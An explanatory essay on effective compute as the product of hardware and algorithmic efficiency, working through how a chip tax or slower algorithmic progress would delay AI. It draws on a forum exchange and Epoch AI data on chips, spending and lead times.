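# Effective compute, its hardware and algorithmic factors, and what slowing either does to AI progress

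## What effective compute is and how the question about a compute tax arose

Effective compute is the amount of computation used to train an AI system, multiplied by how efficiently the training methods turn computation into capability. Both factors have grown quickly for more than a decade. Developers run more and faster chips each year, and researchers keep finding ways to get the same result from fewer calculations. Forecasters combine the two factors into one number so they can extrapolate it. The number also matters to anyone who wants to slow AI down, because a government can tax chips much more easily than better methods, but chips account for only part of the growth.

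Computation is measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each of which is one addition or multiplication of two numbers. Training a neural network means repeatedly adjusting its internal numbers, called parameters, to improve its outputs, and every adjustment takes arithmetic. Physical compute (C) is the total number of FLOP used to train a model. According to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, an expert review of the evidence on advanced AI, the largest training runs have probably passed 10²⁶ FLOP.

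A language model learns first by predicting the next piece of text. Its pretraining loss is its average error on text it has not seen, before any later training by trial and reward. Lower is better. A scaling law is a regularity, found by experiment, that relates the loss to the size of the training effort. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, built its 2023 forecasting model on a law that Hoffmann and colleagues had estimated the year before:

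L = L₀ + a·N^(−0.34) + b·D^(−0.28)

L is the loss, N the number of parameters, D the amount of training text, and a and b are constants. L₀ is the loss that would remain however large the model and its data became. Doubling the parameters shrinks the second term by about 21 per cent, and doubling the text shrinks the third by about 18 per cent. Training compute grows roughly with the product of N and D, so more compute lowers the loss, but each further reduction takes more compute than the last.

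Now suppose that an established method needs 3 units of computation to bring the loss down to some target, and that a new method gets there with 1. The new method has a compute-equivalent gain of 3, since the old one would need three times the computation to match it. Take the old method as the reference and give it an algorithmic efficiency (A) of 1. The new method then has A = 3. A developer who spends 4 units on the new method has performed only 4 units of physical compute, but has a model as good as the old method would have produced with 12. Those 12 units are the effective compute:

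E = C × A

"Algorithmic" is a loose label here, because better training data also raises A.

Anson Ho draws the same definition as a graph in Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* (2026), with capability on the vertical axis and training compute on the horizontal axis. Each method traces a rising line, and the new method's line sits to the left of the old one by the compute-equivalent gain. Ho acknowledges that the two lines may not be parallel, in which case the gain depends on how much compute the developer uses, and A has no single value. Ho also notes a problem with distillation, in which a developer trains a model on the outputs of a larger one. Distillation reduces the compute needed to reach existing capabilities but does not make higher ones possible, so at the frontier it does not work like extra compute.

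A more basic difficulty is that effective compute is a counterfactual quantity. Developers do not train old designs on a thousand times the computation to see how they would perform, so most large figures for E rest on extrapolation.

### Growth on a logarithmic scale

On an ordinary plot, a quantity that grows by a fixed factor each year soon runs off the top of the page. A logarithmic scale gives equal ratios equal spacing, so the step from 1 to 10 is as tall as the step from 10 to 100. On this scale, the quantity climbs the same distance every year, forming a straight line whose slope is the growth rate. Logarithms also turn products into sums, so if g is a yearly logarithmic growth rate, then g_E = g_C + g_A.

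As an illustration, not an estimate of current trends, suppose physical compute (C) grows 4x a year and the algorithmic factor (A) grows 3x a year. Effective compute (E) then grows 12x a year. In natural logarithms, E grows by 2.485 a year, with 1.386 from hardware and 1.099 from algorithms. A policy could halve C once without changing its later growth, or it could leave today's C alone and cut its growth from 4x to 2x a year.

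| Years from now | E, undisturbed | E, after a one-time halving of C | E, with C growing 2x a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 1 | 12 | 6 | 6 |
| 2 | 144 | 72 | 36 |
| 3 | 1,728 | 864 | 216 |

The one-time halving is a level shift. On a logarithmic plot, it produces a line parallel to the original but a constant distance below it, or equivalently a constant time behind it (a little over three months in this illustration). Slower growth of C is a slope change. Its line starts at the same point as the original and falls further behind over time, by about three months after one year and ten months after three years. Both cases are at 6 after one year, so someone who looked only then could not tell them apart.

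### From image classifiers to takeoff models

The idea of multiplying the two trends goes back at least to OpenAI's early work on measuring progress. In *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks*, Hernandez and Brown (2020) measured how much computation it took to match AlexNet, the image-recognition network that set off the boom in neural networks in 2012. By 2019 the best design needed 44 times less. They multiplied the gain achieved by 2018, a factor of 25, by the 300,000-fold growth in computation that Amodei and Hernandez had earlier found in the largest training runs between 2012 and 2018, and estimated that the effective compute available to the largest experiments had grown 7.5-million-fold.

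They wrote that the two trends were "somehow multiplicative" and labelled that part of the paper as more speculative than the rest. Their definition compared the computation needed to train 2018's models with the computation needed to scale up 2012's models to the same capabilities, using more data and some tuning "but nothing more clever than that". They had first considered asking what an elite team in 2012 could have done with a huge supply of computation, but dropped the idea because nobody could observe the answer. They also thought 25 was probably too low, because measuring efficiency from AlexNet onwards leaves out the gains AlexNet itself brought.

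The best-known AI forecast of that year uses the same multiplication. Cotra (2020), in *Forecasting TAI with biological anchors*, a report for the grant-maker Open Philanthropy, estimated how much computation it would take to train a transformative AI (TAI) using 2020 algorithms. A TAI is one with effects on the scale of the industrial revolution. Cotra posted the report in September as *Draft report on AI timelines*. The model lowers the requirement each year as algorithms improve, and raises the available computation as chips get cheaper and budgets grow. Dividing the requirement by A is equivalent to multiplying the supply by A, so an error in A can matter as much as an error about chips. The forecast centred on the 2050s, a date that Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* treats as no longer plausible. Epoch AI cites a diagnosis that underestimating algorithmic progress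 may have made the forecast more than a decade too late.

Davidson's 2023 Open Philanthropy report, *What a Compute-Centric Framework Says About Takeoff Speeds*, defines "Effective compute = software * physical compute". In its example, one FLOP with 2025 software might be worth ten with 2020 software. Davidson also used effective compute to measure how far AI is from artificial general intelligence (AGI), which could perform all cognitive tasks. The summary, *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff*, gives a best guess of 10,000x for the gap between AGI and AI that could readily perform 20 per cent of these tasks, weighted by economic value. In a forecast based on this measure, slower growth in either software or physical compute delays the arrival of AGI.

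### The exchange under "Updating my AI timelines"

Matthew Barnett had been offering bets against people who expected transformative AI soon. On 5 December 2022, he posted *Updating my AI timelines* on the forum LessWrong, explaining that he had moved much of the way towards their view. His median date was now about 2047, and the most likely year was around 2035. He still thought people underestimated delays from regulation, but he had cut his own estimate of the delay from 20 years to between 3 and 10.

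In the comments, one reader expected regulation to hold back the broad use of AI without much affecting when AI could cause an existential catastrophe. Another found this surprising, since a tax on GPUs, the chips that do most AI training, should straightforwardly lengthen timelines. The first reader explained that they meant rules against deploying AI and replacing jobs, and that rules slowing development would delay the danger but be much harder to bring about. The discussion then turned to what level of taxation would delay things by even one year.

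The participant who answered was unsure, because the answer depended on the rate of algorithmic progress, which nobody knew. The same participant saw a better than 10 per cent chance of "draconian controls" that would cut the largest actors' effective compute by more than 99 per cent from its free-market path. The participant added that such controls would slow both factors, because researchers with less hardware could run fewer experiments on algorithms. Someone else objected that a tax would not apply in countries that declined to impose it, and that a firm able to design a dedicated AI chip, which is simpler than a GPU, could sell it there at a large advantage. They gave the example of Bitmain, a maker of cryptocurrency-mining chips that had moved into AI.

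The comment that framed the later argument assumed a worldwide tax so that evasion would not be an issue. Its writer argued that because effective compute was doubling more than once a year, "a global 100% surtax on GPUs and AI ASICs" would delay AGI by only months. (ASICs are chips designed for a single kind of task.) Proposals for a compute tax vary. *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, a newsletter essay against the policy, distinguishes taxes on the stock of chips and data centres from taxes on their use, and the surtax in this thread falls on the chips.

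The commenter didn't show their reasoning, but it is easy to reconstruct. A 100% surtax doubles the price of a chip if sellers pass all of it on to buyers. A developer with a fixed budget then buys half as many chips, which halves C and, if A stays the same, halves E. When effective compute doubles more than once a year, growth makes up for this loss in less than a year.

One reply asked where the doubling rate came from, and whether it described the largest training runs or all the effective compute in the world. The two can grow at different rates, because a developer can enlarge its biggest run by giving it more of the chips it already has. The claim seems to hold for the largest runs, whose physical compute has grown about 5x a year, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*. That is more than two doublings a year, before counting any gain from algorithms.

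Another participant wondered whether the product form might help. If hardware and algorithms multiply, slowing one alone may achieve little, but it could "pave the way" for a larger effect once policy slowed the other as well. This participant could think of only five ways to slow algorithmic progress: changing what researchers publish, improving security, pausing research with alarming models, using immigration rules to shrink the talent pool, and persuading researchers to work on something else.

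The participant gave up this hope in an edit to the same comment, concluding that even a 100% tax would not really change the slope of the compute curve. It would only move the curve to the right, and a real multiplicative effect would need an intervention that changed the slope. The last reply was that people designing a tax explicitly to cause delay could probably find a version that delayed things for longer, and that a few months would be quite helpful anyway.

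The thread leaves three questions open.

Halving both C and A leaves a quarter of E, so the cuts multiply in their effect on E. But the participants cared about time, and having a quarter of the effective compute need not mean four times the delay.

The rebuilt argument for "only months" holds only if slower hardware progress doesn't slow algorithmic progress. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) gives a reason to doubt this: if efficiency gains come mainly from methods whose benefits appear at large scale, then limits on compute, including legal ones, may substantially slow algorithmic progress. *Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* (2025) assumes a strong dependence, treating experiment compute (X), the computation spent on research runs, as the only input to better algorithms, partly to keep the mathematics simple. However, Davidson pointed out in a September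 2023 talk at the AI company Anthropic that many improvements after the main training run, such as better prompting, need no large experiments. A chip tax would barely affect those improvements.

The edited comment assumed that a constant tax doesn't change the slope. That holds if, after the initial drop, budgets and chip performance grow just as they would have without the tax. If the tax also discourages investment in the next generation of chips, or if its rate rises every year, the taxed line is no longer parallel to the untaxed one.

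## The arithmetic of slowing one factor or both

We assume for now that physical compute (C) and algorithmic efficiency (A) grow independently, so that fewer chips would not slow research on algorithms and better algorithms would not change how many chips developers buy. Both parts of this assumption may be false. Researchers need chips to test their ideas, and Epoch AI's *Algorithmic progress likely spurs more spending on compute not less* argues that efficiency gains likely raise spending. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, discusses methods that help more in larger training runs, so a cut in C could also lower A. But if the factors are independent, every delay can be calculated from two growth rates and a logarithm, which gives a baseline for judging how much these dependencies matter.

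In the illustrative case, with C growing 4x a year and A growing 3x, the logarithmic growth rates of the two factors add up to the rate for E:

g_E = g_C + g_A = 1.386 + 1.099 = 2.485

Each additional factor only adds another term. Hernandez and Brown, for example, split the growth of physical compute into two terms, one for better hardware and one for more spending and more chips working in parallel. Algorithms are the third term.

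At constant rates, E grows by a factor of e^(g_E × T) in T years. Setting this equal to a target factor R and solving for T gives

T = ln R / g_E

A 1,000-fold increase in effective compute therefore takes 6.908 / 2.485 = 2.78 years in the illustrative case.

### One-time cuts

Suppose a policy cuts C by a factor of k today and leaves its later growth alone. To reach the old target, E must now grow by k × R instead of R. That takes (ln R + ln k) / g_E years, so

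delay = ln k / g_E

R has dropped out. A level shift costs the same time whether the target is near or far.

Halving C delays a developer by 0.693 / 2.485 = 0.279 years, or 3.3 months. Halving A as well adds another 3.3 months, because ln(2 × 2) = ln 2 + ln 2. A developer with a quarter of the effective compute is therefore about 6.7 months behind the original path, twice the delay of a developer with half. The delay doesn't depend on which factor is cut or on the order of the cuts.

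Halving the hardware factor, C, delays hardware more than it delays effective compute. C grows 4x a year, which means it doubles every six months, so halving it puts it six months behind schedule. Effective compute falls only 3.3 months behind, because it also grows as algorithms improve. Someone who reads the delay off a chart of chip supply will therefore overestimate how far the policy has set back effective compute.

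Even very large cuts to C cause limited delays, because the delay grows with the logarithm of the factor by which C is reduced. Removing 90 per cent of C delays progress by 11 months. The "draconian controls" imagined in the forum exchange would delay it by 22 months if they were a single 99 per cent cut followed by normal growth.

These figures depend on how fast E is growing, and the illustrative rates may be too low. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware*, a set of rough notes from May 2025, collects estimates of around 4x to 5x a year for physical compute. Its best guess for software is 6.3x a year. This starts from about 4x and is adjusted upward for methods that gain more at larger scales, an adjustment the author calls highly uncertain. With 4.5x for compute and 6.3x for software, E would grow 28x a year, and halving C would delay it by only two and a half months.

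### Lasting cuts to growth

A slope change works differently. In what follows, halving a growth rate means halving its logarithm, so that C grows 2x a year instead of 4x, and A grows 1.73x (the square root of 3) instead of 3x. If the total growth rate falls from g_E to a lower value h, then

delay = ln R × (1/h − 1/g_E)

This time the delay depends on R. Every delay is twice as long for a target of 1,000,000x as for 1,000x, because the logarithm is twice as large. In the illustrative case, halving g_C causes a longer delay than halving C once for any target above 6x.

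The table gives the results for a 1,000-fold target.

| Change | Later growth of E per year | Years to 1,000x | Delay in years |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 12x | 2.78 | 0 |
| C at half, once | 12x | 3.06 | 0.28 |
| C and A at half, once | 12x | 3.34 | 0.56 |
| g_C at half | 6x | 3.86 | 1.08 |
| g_A at half | 6.9x | 3.57 | 0.79 |
| g_C and g_A at half | 3.5x | 5.56 | 2.78 |
| g_C and g_A at half, and C at half once | 3.5x | 6.12 | 3.34 |

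Halving g_C causes a delay of 1.08 years, and halving g_A causes a delay of 0.79 years. The unrounded delays add up to 1.86 years. Halving both causes a delay of 2.78 years, about 11 months more than the sum.

The extra time comes from the division in T = ln R / g_E. Because T is inversely proportional to total growth, subtracting the same amount from a smaller total adds more time. Halving g_A, the algorithmic growth rate, always removes 0.549 from the yearly total. When the total is 2.485, this lengthens the wait from 2.78 to 3.57 years, a delay of about nine months. If hardware has already slowed and the total starts at 1.792, the same change lengthens the wait from 3.86 to 5.56 years, a delay of about 20 months.

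Each policy's share of the joint delay therefore depends on which comes first, because the second gets credit for the extra 11 months.

When the cuts are small, slowing both factors together adds little to the sum of the separate delays. Slowing both by 10 per cent delays the 1,000-fold target by 3.7 months, about six days more than that sum. The extra delay grows without limit as the cuts approach a complete stop. If only C stopped growing, algorithmic progress alone would reach the target in 6.29 years, and if only A stopped, hardware growth alone would reach it in 4.98 years, but E would never reach it if both stopped.

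The answer "never" depends on E describing a single training run of fixed size. *Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* (2026) instead adds up computation over the years, with a constant yearly budget of physical resources. If efficiency stops improving, this total still grows, but only linearly, so it would take 1,000 years to reach 1,000 times the first year's total.

Halving one factor's growth rate slows effective compute in proportion to that factor's share of total logarithmic growth. In the illustrative case hardware supplies 56 per cent of that growth, so halving g_C removes 28 per cent of the total and halving g_A removes 22 per cent. The shares were much less even from 2012 to 2018, when physical compute supplied about 80 per cent by Hernandez and Brown's figures. Halving the growth rate of algorithmic efficiency would have reduced the 7.5-million-fold rise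 in effective compute over that period to 1.5-million-fold, and halving the growth rate of physical compute would have reduced it to about 14,000-fold.

Questions about slowing AI often don't make clear whether they mean a level or a growth rate. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (2024) reports a survey that asked researchers how much slower AI progress would have been over the past decade with only half as much of each of five inputs. On average, they thought that halving the fall in computing costs would have slowed progress the most, and halving researcher effort or algorithmic progress the least, although the answers were fairly even across the inputs. Surprisingly many people answered 0 or 100 per cent, and the paper suggests that they may have misunderstood the question.

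The misunderstanding could have arisen if respondents confused slower growth in an input with a lower level of it. If the inputs are independent, halving the growth of one cannot remove more than half of all growth, so an answer of 100 per cent is too high. But 0 per cent is right if a respondent pictured half as many researchers throughout the decade, with their number growing as fast as it really did. This level shift would have left the field further back at the end of the decade, but moving at the same speed.

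### A one-time cut buys more time when growth is slow

The last two rows of the table differ only by one halving of C. With both growth rates at half, that halving causes a delay of 0.56 years, or 6.7 months, compared with 3.3 months at full growth. The delay is ln k / g_E, and it doubles because g_E is half as large while ln k is unchanged.

So a one-time cut causes a longer delay if something else, whether or not it is a policy, is already slowing growth. *Recent and forecasted rates of software and hardware* forecasts that growth in physical compute will fall from 4.5x a year to 1.55x between 2028 and 2031. If A kept growing 3x a year, the delay from halving C would rise from 3.2 months to 5.4. The notes also forecast that the number of AI researchers will grow more slowly from about 2028, which could slow A and lengthen the delay further.

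Longer lead times are one practical cause of such a slowdown. According to Epoch AI's *Compute scaling will slow down due to increasing lead times*, each further tenfold increase in scale adds about a year to the time between a project's start and its first use. Direct extrapolation would put a trillion-dollar computing cluster around 2030, but longer lead times move it to around 2035. The hardware would arrive about five years later, but effective compute would be delayed by less, because algorithms would keep improving in the meantime.

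### What adds and what multiplies

The participant who hoped that slowing one factor might "pave the way" for slowing the other used "multiplicative" in two senses: that E is the product of C and A, and that slowing both factors achieves more than the sum of what slowing each achieves alone. The first does not imply the second, because whether the second holds depends on which quantity is used to measure the effect.

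Epidemiologists face the same problem when they study two causes of one disease. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* defines additive interaction as a joint effect that differs from the sum of the separate effects, and multiplicative interaction as one that differs from their product. *Causal inference and effect estimation using observational data* explains that if both factors are causes, the effect of one will vary with the other on at least one of these scales. Two people who agree on all the facts can therefore disagree about whether the causes interact if they use different scales.

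At a fixed date, reductions in the two factors multiply in their effect on effective compute, whether they come from one-time cuts or slower growth. Halving g_C for one year leaves E at 50 per cent of what it would have been, and halving g_A leaves it at 58 per cent. Halving both leaves it at 29 per cent, the product of those two fractions.

If E starts at 100 units, halving either factor alone removes 50 units and halving both removes 75. Measured in units of E, the joint effect is smaller than the sum of the separate effects.

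Measured in time, the delays from level shifts add exactly, at 3.3 months each. Slowing both growth rates has a larger effect than either the sum or the product of the separate effects. Halving g_C makes the wait for a 1,000-fold increase 1.39 times as long, and halving g_A makes it 1.28 times as long. The product of these is 1.78, but halving both makes the wait twice as long. Slope changes simply add only in the overall growth rate, which falls by 0.693 when hardware growth is halved and by 0.549 when algorithmic growth is halved.

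The participant's later edit is therefore correct, assuming that a constant tax doesn't change the growth rate of hardware. If a tax halves C once, at whatever rate that takes, combining it with a one-time cut in A delays progress by no more than the sum of their separate delays. The original hope was right about growth rates, because a policy that slowed hardware growth would increase the delay from every later measure, whether that measure was a one-time cut or a change in growth rate.

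Effective compute (E) is the product of a hardware factor (C) and an algorithmic factor (A), so halving C halves E however large A is. The product form therefore does not imply that slowing one factor achieves little on its own. A cut in C delays progress only briefly because later growth soon makes up for it.

The extra 11 months in the table are a statistical interaction, because the calculation assumed that hardware and algorithms are independent. *Measuring additive interaction using odds ratios* distinguishes statistical interaction, which depends on the chosen model, from biological interaction, in which causes depend on each other in producing an effect. If a chip shortage also slowed research, that would be a causal interaction, and its delay would add to the 11 months.

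### From effective compute to capability

All these delays are in reaching a given level of effective compute, E. If capability depends on E alone and rises with it, they are also delays in capability, because each level of capability corresponds to one value of E and a model reaches both on the same day. The delay from a level shift is therefore the same whatever the exact shape of the relationship.

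*Continued AI Scaling Requires Repeated Efficiency Doublings* uses a very flat relationship, in which the part of the loss that more computation can remove falls as a power of accumulated compute, with an exponent of 0.063. A 1,000-fold increase in E removes only 35 per cent of that part. Halving C still delays the improvement by 3.3 months.

*Forecasting AI Time Horizon Under Compute Slowdowns* works with a steeper measure, the time horizon. This is the length of task, in human working time, that an AI agent completes with 50 per cent reliability. Its model writes the horizon as a function of A × C and differentiates the logarithm:

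growth of the time horizon = elasticity × (g_C + g_A)

The elasticity is the percentage by which the time horizon lengthens when E rises by one per cent. The paper estimates it at 0.454, from two families of models, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5. Models within each family share the same algorithms but differ in training compute. At that elasticity, the illustrative 12x annual growth in effective compute doubles the time horizon about every seven months, close to the trend from 2019 to 2025. Two families are limited evidence, though, and the fitted line flattened somewhat at the top.

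If each further gain in capability takes more effective compute than the last, a distant goal has a larger R, and the delay from a slope change grows with ln R. When the paper allowed for such diminishing returns, a forecast slowdown in compute growth delayed AI with a one-week time horizon by seven years instead of two. Those figures assume that slower compute growth also slows algorithmic progress, so they are not directly comparable with the table. A level shift would cause the same delay with or without diminishing returns.

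Capability does not depend on E alone, partly because researchers often measure algorithmic efficiency by pretraining loss. Kaplan (2026) points out in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* that this loss does not depend on the reinforcement learning that follows pretraining, when a model learns skills such as solving science problems and writing code. Two models with equal E by this measure can therefore have different capabilities, and better reinforcement learning could produce a capability sooner without changing the loss.

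The computation a model uses while working also matters. AISI, the UK government's AI Security Institute, looked at 211 software tasks and 78 hacking exercises and recorded the fewest tokens (chunks of text) any agent had needed to solve each one. Tasks that take humans longer needed more tokens, so a fixed token budget runs out on the longest tasks first and can make a model look less capable than it is. A developer short of training compute could make up some of the delay by letting an existing model work longer on each task. But a chip shortage that also reduced the computation available for running models would immediately lower what they could do in practice, before it affected any training run.

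## What makes physical compute grow

The arithmetic so far has treated g_C as a single number, but physical compute is itself a product:

C = number of chips × peak speed of each chip × length of the run × utilisation

Peak speed is the number of operations a chip can perform per second according to its specifications. Utilisation is the fraction of that speed the chip reaches in practice, which is below one partly because chips have to wait for data. The logarithmic growth rates of the four factors add up to g_C. Some of the factors have a ceiling, so the growth of C could slow even without a policy to slow it.

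### Chips, speed and time

Epoch AI estimated each factor's contribution from 63 models published since 2018. Each was among the ten largest by training compute when it came out, and none was adapted from an existing model. Epoch fitted a straight line to the logarithm of each factor over time, then repeated the fit on 500 random resamples of the models to see how much the slope varied.

| Factor | Growth per year | 10th to 90th percentile | Share of growth |
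|---|---|---|---|
| Number of chips | 1.69x | 1.50x to 1.91x | about 40% |
| Length of the run | 1.53x | 1.37x to 1.71x | about 33% |
| Peak speed of each chip | 1.41x | 1.36x to 1.48x | about 27% |

A factor's share is the logarithm of its yearly growth divided by the sum of the three logarithms.

The three rates multiply to 3.6x a year, less than the 4.2x that the same analysis found when it measured training compute directly. The figures differ because the records for some models include the chips but not the training duration, or the reverse. Among models with all three figures, the product grew 4.3x a year. Each factor's share of the growth also depends somewhat on which models are counted. Counting only the five largest at any time raises the share due to chip numbers from 40 to 48 per cent.

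The table omits utilisation because Epoch AI had estimates for only 22 models. Those estimates suggest that utilisation grew by about 1.1x a year, with an interval that includes no growth.

### Spending and price-performance

Physical compute also equals the money spent on a run multiplied by the operations each dollar buys. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, a dashboard updated in November 2026, training costs are rising 3.5x a year and chip performance per dollar 1.49x. Multiplying these rates gives 5.2x a year, close to the measured 5x for the largest language models. Spending accounts for about three-quarters of this growth in logarithmic terms. The growth in spending includes the growth in run length, because keeping the same chips busy for longer costs more.

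Price-performance, the amount of computing performance a dollar buys, has grown more slowly than chip performance because newer chips cost more. By Epoch AI's figures, Nvidia's GB300 has about 200 times the performance of the 2016 P100 but costs 5.5 times as much after inflation, so a dollar buys about 37 times as much performance. Over the roughly nine years between the two chips, performance grew 1.8x a year and price-performance grew 1.5x.

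The seller's margin also affects price-performance. Google's TPU v6e is slightly slower than Nvidia's H100 but delivers nearly six times as much performance per dollar, partly because Google designs the chip itself and pays only what its manufacturing partners charge. Price-performance can also change without any change in engineering if, for example, a government taxes chips.

The 1.49x rate has a 90 per cent interval of 1.36x to 1.66x, and growth was very uneven over the period it covers. Price-performance rose only 6 per cent a year from 2023 to mid-2024, then roughly doubled each year as buyers moved to Nvidia's Blackwell generation. The estimate covers only three years and little more than one change of chip generation, so it is weak evidence about the next decade.

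### One run, one laboratory and the world

The largest training run, a laboratory's total computing power and the world's stock of AI chips all grow at different rates. Another product links them:

computing power in one run = world stock × laboratory's share of the stock × run's share of the laboratory

| Quantity | Growth per year | Period |
|---|---|---|
| Training compute of the largest language models | 5x | since 2020 |
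| OpenAI's total computing power | about 4x | 2024 and 2025 |
| World's installed AI computing power | about 3x | 2025 |
| Computing power of new chips sold | 2.5x | since 2024 |

Epoch AI estimates a 90 per cent interval of 4x to 6x for the 5x figure, but the figure may not describe the newest models. Data on closed models are sparse after early 2025, and Kaplan reports that most Claude models released in 2026 used under 10²⁶ operations.

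The most recent figures for laboratories come from Epoch AI's *Data Insights*, which reported in November 2026 that Anthropic's spending on compute was growing 4x a year and OpenAI's 3x. Their computing power should be growing faster than their spending, because a dollar buys more compute each year.

Worldwide sales of compute have most recently grown 2.5x a year, down from about 6x in 2023, when demand surged after the release of ChatGPT. The installed stock is the sum of past sales, so its growth rate changes later than that of sales. If sales keep growing 2.5x a year, the stock will eventually grow at that rate too. The large cloud companies have been raising their capital spending by about 70 per cent a year. Multiplying that 1.7x growth by the 1.49x annual improvement in price-performance gives 2.5x. Price-performance therefore accounts for over 40 per cent of the growth in world supply,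 compared with about a quarter of the growth in the largest training runs.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used 10 to 15 per cent of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. It puts OpenAI's computing power at 1.7 million H100-equivalents (the number of H100 chips that would perform as many operations per second) and the world's at 12 to 16 million, depending on how long new chips take to install.

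OpenAI disclosed that its data centres drew 1.9 gigawatts, up from 0.2 two years earlier. Epoch AI used Nvidia's sales to convert this power into a number of chips, and its *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) gives a range of 1.25 to 2.19 million. A separate calculation from OpenAI's cloud bills gives 1.64 million, so the estimate doesn't depend on the power figure alone.

Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) adds estimates of the AI chips used by Google DeepMind, Anthropic, Meta and SpaceXAI. Together with OpenAI, they use about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, or between 38 and 51 per cent of the computing power of the world's working AI chips. The rest runs recommendation systems, smaller developers' models and much else.

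A laboratory can therefore keep enlarging its training runs for a while after growth in the world's chip supply slows, for example by moving chips from other work. In 2025 OpenAI used about half its computing power to serve users and half for research and training. In 2024 most of its research and training compute went to experiments rather than final training runs.

Suppose a training run uses a tenth of a laboratory's chips. If the run's compute grows 5x a year, the laboratory's total compute grows 3x a year, and the run's length stays the same, the run would need every chip the laboratory has after four and a half years. Long before then, the laboratory would have to give up experiments or customers. Total capacity was already a constraint at the start of 2025, when OpenAI had around 500,000 GPUs. According to Transformer's *Where have the really big AI models gone?*, a run of 10²⁷ FLOP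 would have taken at least 200,000 of them.

The other way is to outbid other users. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to pay up to 15 billion dollars a year to rent all of Colossus 1, a data centre that xAI had built for its own models, and part of its successor. The deal gave Anthropic more compute without adding to the world's total. OpenAI and Anthropic have the revenue for more such deals. Epoch AI's *An update on AI's most important number* (2026) puts their combined annualised revenue at 105 billion dollars in August 2026, up from 30 billion at the start of the year.

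The leading laboratories can't keep increasing their share of the world's compute indefinitely either. In an illustration by Epoch AI, the top two together start with 20 per cent, and their compute grows 4x a year while the world's grows 3x. Their share doubles in about two and a half years and reaches roughly 80 per cent within five. If the world's compute grew only 2.5x a year, they would reach 80 per cent in about three years. After that, their compute could grow little faster than the world's.

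A slowdown in chip production might take years to affect the largest training runs. Anyone judging a policy to slow production by those runs alone could conclude too early that it had failed.

### Longer lead times

Larger projects take longer to prepare. A developer can rent enough chips for a small run within days. Epoch AI estimated in 2025 that buying up to a billion dollars' worth of chips takes about half a year, building a data centre takes one to two years, and building a leading-edge chip factory takes four to five years. It bases on these estimates its rule that each tenfold increase in scale adds about a year of lead time.

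The projected delay for a trillion-dollar cluster, from around 2030 to around 2035, seems longer than this rule alone would imply, since OpenAI had about $15 billion worth of compute in 2025 and a trillion is less than two tenfold increases away. The argument also assumes that investors wait to see what one generation of hardware earns before they pay for the next, so each wait delays all later generations.

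A simple reconstruction gives nearly the same date. In the direct extrapolation, the value of OpenAI's compute grows 2.2x a year and reaches a trillion dollars in a little over five years. In the reconstruction, each 2.2-fold step takes a year plus the lead time that growth so far has added. After the first tenfold increase, a step takes two years, and growth has fallen from 2.2x to 1.5x a year. Near a trillion dollars, a step takes 2.8 years and growth is down to 1.3x a year. The added lead time totals nearly five years.

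This slope change happens without any policy, and it is more severe than the cases in the earlier table, where growth fell once to a lower constant rate and the delay was proportional to ln R, the logarithm of the target. Because growth keeps falling here, the delay rises with the square of ln R, so doubling the number of tenfold steps quadruples the delay.

Developments since 2025 only partly support the forecast. Gigawatt-scale data centres take about two years to build, as expected. But OpenAI's spending has grown faster than the 2.2x baseline, and investors have been less cautious than assumed. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) traces nearly 50 billion dollars of debt for a programme that Anthropic announced when its annualised revenue was below 9 billion dollars. Google and Broadcom, which gain from selling the chips, guaranteed part of the debt.

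Lead times can also be shorter than the rule implies, as when xAI built Colossus 1 in 122 days. The 2025 analysis acknowledged that the effect might be half as large, which would cut the delay estimated in the reconstruction to about two and a half years. However, some of the laboratories' continued growth came from renting capacity that others had built, so it is weaker evidence against a slowdown than it looks.

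### Which factors can keep growing

Run length is probably closest to its limit. Among the largest language models, Epoch AI found that it has grown about 1.4x a year since 2020. But a developer who wants the best possible model by a fixed date has to choose between starting early, to train for longer, and starting late, with better chips and methods. If a run uses the technology available at its start, and technology improves at a logarithmic rate g, then a run of length d yields

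result ∝ d × e^(−g × d)

This is largest when d = 1/g. If algorithms improve 3x a year and price-performance improves 1.35x a year, g is 1.40 and the best run length is 0.71 years, or 8.6 months. On the current trend, runs would reach that length around May 2027, with a 90 per cent interval from August 2025 to September 2029.

*Empirical Evidence Against "The Longest Training Run"* compared the model with past training runs. It found that their lengths were consistent with all but the shortest of the model's upper bounds, but that the data did not support the model's account of researchers' behaviour. The ceiling could still be roughly right for other reasons. Redwood Research's *What's going on with AI progress and trends?* (2025) predicts that run lengths will stop growing, and perhaps shrink, because faster algorithmic progress makes committing to a method early a bigger disadvantage.

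By the same formula, C depends slightly on how fast A grows. If policy halved the rate of algorithmic progress, the best length for a training run would rise from 8.6 months to about 14. Developers could then recover some of the lost progress by training for longer, but this would be a one-time increase in C of at most 1.6 times.

If run length stops growing and nothing replaces it, growth in C falls from 5x to about 3.6x a year. Developers could make up the difference by adding chips faster, but that gets harder as runs grow. Epoch AI's *Data Movement Bottlenecks to Large-Scale Model Training* calculated that beyond about 2 × 10²⁸ FLOP in a three-month run, moving data between and within chips would take longer than the arithmetic, so utilisation would fall. That is 40 times the compute of the largest known run, Grok 4, and at 5x growth a year, runs would reach it in a little over two years.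 Better networks or longer runs would raise the limit, though utilisation can never exceed 100 per cent.

The number of chips has no such ceiling, but it depends on factories and money. In May 2025 Redwood Research guessed that AI chips took up about 15 per cent of chip-factory capacity, which leaves fewer than three doublings before growth requires new factories. Capital spending on AI is approaching a trillion dollars a year, almost 1 per cent of world output. In June 2026, according to Epoch AI's *AI data centers*, the five largest cloud companies were on track to spend more than the cash from their operations in the third quarter, so further increases would depend more on borrowing.

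For the world's supply of compute to grow 4x a year while price-performance grows 1.49x a year, spending would have to grow 2.7x a year. Starting from a trillion dollars in 2027, it would pass 19 trillion in 2030, about a sixth of today's world output. Without a huge acceleration in economic growth, spending growth will have to slow.

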